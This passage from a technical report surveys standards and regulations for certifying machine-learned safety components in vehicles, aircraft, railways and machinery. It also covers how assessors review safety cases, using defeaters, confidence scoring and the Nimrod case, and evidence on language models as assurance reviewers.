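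ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers that part. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.) Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle, manage the data through its own life cycle, verify the component, analyse its possible failures, and monitor it in service. They then combine the results into an assurance argument, for which an annex provides an outline.

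UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists many topics the case must address, but sets no minimum performance. To comply, a developer must therefore argue that its own limits are strict enough, and an assessor must judge that argument.

UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 require an assurance argument, but both standards are voluntary unless a law, contract or authority makes them binding. TR 5469 is purely informative, so it does not mandate one, although *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) states that all three do.

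EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to document their safety concept. The approval authority assesses it, audits the company's safety management and has the vehicle tested. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, so normally no federal official accepts a safety case before a car goes on sale.

Both UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 use safety performance indicators to extend the safety argument into service. These indicators show whether a claim in the safety case still holds, whereas an ordinary performance measure might track the share of pedestrians that a detector finds. Locherer and colleagues suggest an alarm when a detector misses the same person in five consecutive frames, followed by an analysis of the cause. Because a detector cannot identify its own misses, another sensor must catch them, or engineers must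 find them later by reviewing the recordings.

### Railways and industry

European railways already rely on safety cases. Under EN 50129, a signalling supplier must submit reports on quality management, safety management and the system's technical safety, along with any related safety cases. An assessor can look in these familiar documents for evidence about a neural network. But EN 50129 has no specific requirements for training data or generalisation, so the developer has to take those requirements from elsewhere.

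Industrial suppliers have a similar problem with IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. Its 2010 edition treats AI mainly as a way of correcting faults in a running system, and recommends against that use at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469, should help fill the gap because a technical specification can contain requirements. Its parts cover requirements, guidance and examples, and it was still a draft in 2025.

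The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. A manufacturer of a safety component that uses machine learning will need a notified body, and can choose between three routes:

- The notified body examines a sample of the product, and the manufacturer then checks its own production.
- The notified body assesses the manufacturer's complete quality system.
- The notified body examines each individual unit.

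This rule may not cover every frozen network. The regulation refers to systems with "self-evolving behaviour", which could mean behaviour learned in training or only behaviour that changes in service. Locherer and colleagues point out that neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act defines the term. The mobile robot that stops for people has a frozen network, so its manufacturer should settle the question with a notified body early. That may take time, because Locherer and colleagues also report a possible shortage of notified bodies for such systems and a lack of assessment methods that existing bodies accept.

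### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies across industries and classes safety components in many regulated products as high-risk. Articles 9 to 15 contain the main technical duties:

| Article | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life |
| 10 | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data that is as complete and free of errors as possible |
| 11 | Write technical documentation before selling the system, and keep it up to date |
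| 12 | Make the system record events automatically |
| 13 | Make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and supply instructions that state its limits |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

Article 17 also requires a quality management system, and Article 43 sets out how to assess conformity. Locherer and colleagues explain that, for machinery, the manufacturer follows one of the three routes above and the notified body also examines the AI component. The notified body can inspect the data sets, request more evidence or tests, obtain access to the model, and require retraining if the data was inadequate, which gives it considerably more access than a report from the developer would.

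The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as safety components for managing road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws regulate. Locherer and colleagues' procedure predates the amendment, so machinery manufacturers need to check it against the amended text.

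For aircraft, cars and trains, the AI Act amends each sector's laws so that future rules must take the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 into account, rather than imposing those articles directly. Article 108 does this for aviation, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response. An avionics company will therefore deal with EASA rather than with a notified body under the Act. This avoids two separate approvals for one component, but the duties take effect only when EASA completes its rules.

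### The four properties compared

The main texts on learned components differ less on specifiability than on explainability:

| Text | Specifiability | Traceability | Robustness | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Component requirements, ODD, data requirements | From raw data to deployed network | Required, along with generalisation | Required for engineers, and for users where relevant |
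| FAA roadmap and characteristics | Requirements on six characteristics | From the system's decisions to requirements | Measured as sensitivity | People must be able to understand or oversee decisions |
| Draft ARP6983/ED-324 | Requirements for component and data | From system requirements to installed component | Part of verifying the model | Users' needs are outside the first issue |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI safety requirements derived from the vehicle | From vehicle requirements to AI component | Depends on the safety requirements | One of several properties to consider |
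| EU AI Act | Intended purpose and data quality | Documentation and event logs | Required at an "appropriate" level | Users must be able to interpret outputs |

None of these texts gives a general figure for how robust a network must be, so every applicant has to set and justify its own limit.

The entries under traceability also refer to different records. Article 12 requires logs of events in service, while EASA's objectives cover the history of the data and the network. An applicant could satisfy one and have almost no evidence for the other.

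### Standards first or applications first?

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the European approach as "standards-first" and the American one as "applications-first". The argument for setting standards first is that developers can find out what evidence they will need before they collect millions of images, every applicant faces the same demands, and an authority is less likely to be pressured into approving a weak method because a project is nearly finished.

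An authority risks writing requirements that nobody knows how to meet. For example, EASA called for quantified generalisation bounds in LM-04 before its own research project had established whether they were practical for deep networks. Standards can also arrive late. The joint committee began work seven years ago, and its first standard is still a draft, even though it excludes the most critical functions.

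Starting with applications lets the authority discover which evidence is useful. Because the first functions are low-risk, a wrong early decision should do little damage. However, the experience may not transfer. Certifying a level D adviser that can be checked against a conventional algorithm teaches an authority little about certifying a camera network at level B. Other companies may not learn much either, since an issue paper belongs to a particular project. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that authorities publish more detailed policy papers for common uses.

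The two approaches overlap in practice. EASA has used special conditions on real projects while preparing its rules, and the FAA takes part in the joint standard. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that in June 2026 the two agencies announced regular reviews by their leaders, covering certification pathways and flight deck automation. Without a common process, a manufacturer may have to certify the same network twice, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the cost could keep useful systems out of aircraft.

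For functions up to level C, it seems better for authorities to approve applications before agreeing on a method, provided that they publish what they accepted and why. Developers can test these functions enough to establish a meaningful failure rate, and real cases would show which objectives are worth keeping. At levels A and B, a mistake could kill everyone on board before service experience revealed it, so the authorities have good reason to agree on a method first.

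## Reviewing the finished argument

An assessor has to decide whether to believe a safety case, usually knowing much less about the system than the people who built it. Length can also make the argument hard to review. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in so much material may end up commenting on the presentation instead of the reasoning.

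### An order of review

The GSN standard uses a four-stage review that Tim Kelly proposed in 2007. The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks the notation, checks that the argument is complete enough to judge, and only then tries to defeat it. For a learned component, five questions cover most of the last stage:

1. Is the top claim the right one? "The detector meets its requirements" is not enough if nobody has shown that a detector that meets them keeps the car from hitting people.
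2. Does each step follow? The assessor supposes that every subclaim is true and looks for a way in which the parent claim could still be false, as with the clear nights missing from the stop-sign argument.
3. Is the evidence about this model version? The hash in the test report should match the hash of the file in the car.
4. Does anyone monitor the assumptions? Each one needs a measurement, a limit, and a person who acts when the measurement passes the limit.
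5. What would prove the claim false? The developers should be able to name a result that would make them withdraw the claim, and show that they looked for it.

Checking in this order saves effort, because a perfect test record is no use if it supports the wrong claim. Some of these checks are also quick. A reviewer who compared SMIRK's requirements with its results table would have noticed in a minute that the two give different limits for the five-image rule.

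### Defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, such as a video of the car driving at someone it should have detected. An undercutting defeater is only a reason for doubt. For example, if the testers mislabelled their images, the detector may still be good, but the test is no longer evidence of that.

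Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made defeaters central to their method, Assurance 2.0. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), asks developers to search for defeaters in order to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain the mechanics. A reviewer can attach a defeater to any claim, reasoning step or piece of evidence. That part of the argument then counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, up to the top. The safety case stays "open" until the developers have dealt with the defeater in one of three ways:

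- They refute it with an argument and evidence of their own.
- They accept that it is right and change the argument, or the system, until it no longer applies.
- They accept it as a residual risk and justify why its likelihood and impact are tolerable.

Developers can keep the resolved defeaters in the file as commentary, because a later reviewer may well have the same doubt.

Here is one defeater for each of the four properties, using the invented pedestrian detector and its requirement CR-31:

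| Property | Defeater | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | CR-31 covers only people who are at least half visible, so it leaves out a child stepping out between parked cars. | A further requirement, or another safeguard for such cases |
| Traceability | Some test encounters may come from drives that the network trained on. | Records of which drive each image came from |
| Robustness | A downpour can begin suddenly, and the car needs 20 seconds to notice that the rain is too heavy for its ODD. | A faster sensor, or an estimate of the risk in those 20 seconds |
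| Explainability | The heat maps highlight people, but they might look the same for an untrained network. | The weight-randomisation check |

The team can answer the traceability defeater. It compares the lists of training and test drives and finds no drive in both. The assessor then attaches a second defeater to this answer, since two separate drives could have followed the same street on the same afternoon. The team checks times and places and finds that 140 of the 6,500 test encounters do come from such drives. It removes them, which leaves 2 failures in 6,360 encounters. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.97 to 0.99 in 1,000, still just under the limit of 1, and the team can now refute the defeater. (Dropping test data after seeing the results is normally suspicious. Here the team chose what to drop only by time and place, and both failures stayed in.)

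The downpour is harder to eliminate, because even a faster sensor would need time to react. Suppose weather records show that such a downpour begins about once in 2,000 hours of driving. The car then spends 20 seconds out of every 2,000 hours, or 1 second in 360,000, in heavy rain that its sensor has not yet detected. If people are no more likely to be on the road at those moments, a detector that missed everyone it encountered then would add only 0.003 failures per 1,000 encounters. The team records this as a residual risk, with the calculation, the weather figure behind it, and the name of the person who accepted the risk.

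### Recurring faults

Five faults deserve a routine check, because a safety case can contain any of them and still look complete:

| Fault | How it shows | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| An average score hides a dangerous subgroup | One figure covers all people and conditions | Failures counted separately for each group, with the size of the group |
| The team set the threshold after seeing the results | The limit is oddly close to the score, or its first dated record is later than the test | The version history of the requirement |
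| The team reused the test data until the network passed | The log lists many models and only one test set | A final test on new data |
| Process compliance stands in for behaviour | The evidence under a claim about performance consists of procedures, minutes and training certificates | Test results for the same claim |
| An attractive explanation stands in for correctness | Heat maps are the only evidence that the detector works | The error rate on independent data |

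In SMIRK's case, a good overall score hid the monitor's problem with the construction worker.

Reusing test data can mislead even an honest team. Suppose a network that only just meets the limit has a 5% chance of passing the test. If a team tests 20 such networks and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Results from the same images are not fully independent, so the real figure would differ, but a reported confidence of 95% would still be far too high.

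Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, show how a process checklist can produce a misleading rating. One published method rates a hazard log by asking whether different people compiled and checked it, whether the records identify their manager, whether they attended the workshops, and whether information on their competence exists. Two engineers whom everyone knows to be incompetent could get top marks on all four questions, since even a record of their incompetence would count as information on their competence.

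### Confidence as a number

Some researchers want to replace the assessor's general impression with a score. Belief-based scoring gives each claim three numbers that add up to 1: b for belief that the claim is true, d for disbelief (belief that it is false), and u for the uncertainty that remains after weighing the evidence. A claim with no evidence scores (0, 0, 1), and one that tests have disproved scores (0, 1, 0).

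The assessor scores the evidence, and formulas carry the scores up to the top claim. If a parent claim needs two independent subclaims, one simple rule is

b = b₁b₂ and d = d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂, with u as the remainder

Suppose "the detector finds people by day" scores (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and "the detector finds people at night" scores (0.80, 0.10, 0.10). The claim that it does both then scores (0.72, 0.145, 0.135).

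*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses scores of this kind to find out how much a top claim depends on one assumption, by changing the assumption's score and recalculating. This is sensible, but the categories are easy to mix up. The paper itself labels an assumption "Full Uncertainty" when its score, (0, 1, 0), means complete disbelief.

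Graydon and Holloway (the same Holloway who set out the Overarching Properties) examined 12 methods for scoring arguments, including several based on belief. They found examples in which nine of the methods gave implausible results. One example concerns a system with 21 hazards:

| Version of the argument | Belief that the hazards are under control | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence for every hazard | 0.80 | 0.10 |
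| The evidence for one hazard indicates that it is still there | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| The same evidence, with 19 of the other hazards described as one | 0.08 | 0.87 |

In one method, belief that a system is safe hardly falls when one hazard turns out to be uncontrolled, because the good evidence about the other hazards outweighs it. Belief then falls sharply when the engineers merely describe the same hazards under fewer headings. In another method, confidence that a system was safe fell only from 90% to 86% when confidence that its hazard list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%.

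Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) present the defence in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. They calculate confidence only after the assessor has resolved every defeater and judged every step of the argument sound. An assessor who followed this order would have rejected the argument with the uncontrolled hazard before calculating anything. They also multiply confidence in a claim by confidence in the conditions it depends on, such as the hazard list being complete. If the assessor has 85% confidence in the hazard list and 90% confidence in the rest of the argument, confidence in the top claim is 76.5%.

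Bloomfield and Rushby agree that in most methods, including their own, one doubtful subclaim among many has only a weak effect on the result. One of their formulas averages subclaims, so scores of 95% and 50% give 72.5%. Graydon and Holloway object that splitting the stronger subclaim into ten parts, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole campaign. That is true of test campaigns, but an assessor would have to remember to lower the scores.

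They have also given up their earlier rule for general use. It multiplied confidence in all the subclaims, so large arguments always scored badly. A hundred independent claims at 99% confidence each would give an overall confidence of only 37%.

The defence is convincing, but it relies on human judgement of soundness, rather than a score, to decide whether to accept a system. The score helps reviewers compare arguments or find the weakest part of one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to propose thresholds.

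People may not be consistent enough to give precise scores. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment in which 31 master's students rated steps in arguments on a five-point scale. When students rated the same step again, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points.

### Do safety cases work?

On 2 September 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts that fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

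Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's main findings. The people who prepared the safety case missed the key dangers. They treated the work as paperwork because they assumed that the Nimrod, having flown for 30 years, was "safe anyway". The inquiry also found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open. Under Assurance 2.0, such a case could not have counted as finished.

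Nancy Leveson criticised safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). One of her objections is confirmation bias, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. She also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, says this claim is why the paper attracted so much attention.

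The accident rates prove little, because dangerous industries have more reason to adopt safety cases. Britain required them offshore only after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Nimrod is also weaker evidence against safety cases than it first appears, because the inquiry concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the accident as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which arguing that a system is safe displaces the work of making it safe.

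Confirmation bias is the more serious objection. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept it as credible, although they reject other criticisms that assume developers write the safety case only at the end of a project. All three work at the University of York, and Hawkins is the lead author of AMLAS, so they have reason to defend safety cases. Yet they call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". The main study they found, from 2017, relied on published literature and interviews, and they describe reports of successful projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes".

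Better evidence would be expensive, because a fair experiment would need two teams to assure the same product, one with a safety case and one without, and few companies would pay for both. Even if one did, accidents are so rare that researchers would probably have to compare the teams by the number of hazards each found.

The main alternative to a safety case is a detailed standard that prescribes what developers must do. This works when engineers know which measures are enough, as they often do for bridges or pressure vessels. Nobody yet knows this for neural networks, so it is still reasonable to require a safety case. The lesson from Nimrod and from Leveson is to pay someone outside the project to try to refute it.

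### Language models as authors and reviewers

A language model could do some of this work, because it can read 500 pages in minutes and has no professional stake in the project, but there is little published evidence that this works. Graydon and Lehman (2025) reviewed 14 works for NASA in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* and concluded that the works had not shown the models to be effective. Some only tested the model on facts about the notation, which it could have learned from manuals on the internet.

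The closest thing to an error rate in Graydon and Lehman's review comes from a test on 58 statements from a safety argument about the Large Hadron Collider. The model fully identified "more than half" of the defeaters that people had listed, so it could have missed or only partly matched nearly half of them. Graydon and Lehman add that the published argument might have been in the model's training data. They give no false-alarm rate, which matters because an assessor has to investigate every suggested defeater.

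Yu and colleagues had four models review four assurance cases, repeating each task five times, for a total of 960 reviews. Each model rated the cases on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (totally incorrect), and the average ratings were all between 2.5 and 3.75. But the models did not agree on which cases were better. On a measure of agreement where 0 means no better than chance, nine of the 12 results were below 0 and the highest was 0.15.

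Some individual comments were useful. One pointed out that the safety case for a drug pump gave no evidence for its claim that the pump prevented overdoses. Yu and colleagues could not calculate error rates because there was no public set of correct reviews to compare with. One researcher rated all the output by hand. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

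An assessor could measure a model's error rate directly by planting known faults in a copy of a real safety case. If the model found all 20 planted faults, the assessor could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 14% of similar faults. The assessor should also count the false alarms on the unaltered safety case. As a step towards such testing in nuclear power, *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, Idaho National Laboratory, 2026) proposes a method for evaluating a Microsoft tool that drafts nuclear safety documents.

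Using a model to write the argument is riskier than using one to criticise it. A false defeater wastes an engineer's time, whereas a plausible but false argument could help get a dangerous car approved. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, suggests that the struggle to write a safety case may be what makes it good. Engineers who have to explain why 10 metres is the right minimum range may discover that it isn't. Graydon and Lehman similarly argue that the thinking is the hard part and that automation cannot remove it. They suggest comparing the models with a simpler aid, such as a checklist of common defeaters.

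### When to reopen the case

Acceptance applies to one model, in one system, under stated conditions. These changes should reopen the case:

| Change | What the assessor should ask for |
|---|---|
| New weights, number format or compiler settings | Test results for the new file on the car's own computer |
| Corrected labels, or a fault in the test data | Recalculated results, even if the network is the same |
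| A wider ODD, such as a new country or a higher speed | A new hazard analysis, and evidence for the added conditions |
| A new camera, or new software that uses the detector's output | A check that the component's requirements still suit the system |
| An assumption that no longer holds | New evidence for every claim that depends on it |
| An accident or near miss, including one in a similar product | An answer to the defeater that it suggests |

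When a change reopens a case, the assessor attaches a defeater to each part that the change affects. Only those parts and the claims above them lose their support, so the assessor does not have to start again. The assessor can find most of the affected parts by following the trace from hazard to test result.

A change of ODD can also make a previously accepted residual risk unacceptable. Suppose the manufacturer starts selling the car in a tropical city where a downpour begins once in every 20 hours of driving instead of once in 2,000. If the detector misses everyone in the 20 seconds before the car detects the rain, this now adds 0.28 failures per 1,000 encounters instead of 0.003. Adding the 0.99 from the test brings the total to 1.27, which exceeds the limit even though the car and its software are the same.

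The operating environment can also change, even if the manufacturer changes nothing. Electric scooters became common on city streets within a few years, and a detector's older training images may not include anyone riding one. The team should therefore set its limits for reopening the case before release, when it has no deployed fleet to protect. It should also decide in advance whether cars already on the road will carry on, avoid the affected conditions, or stop while the case is open.
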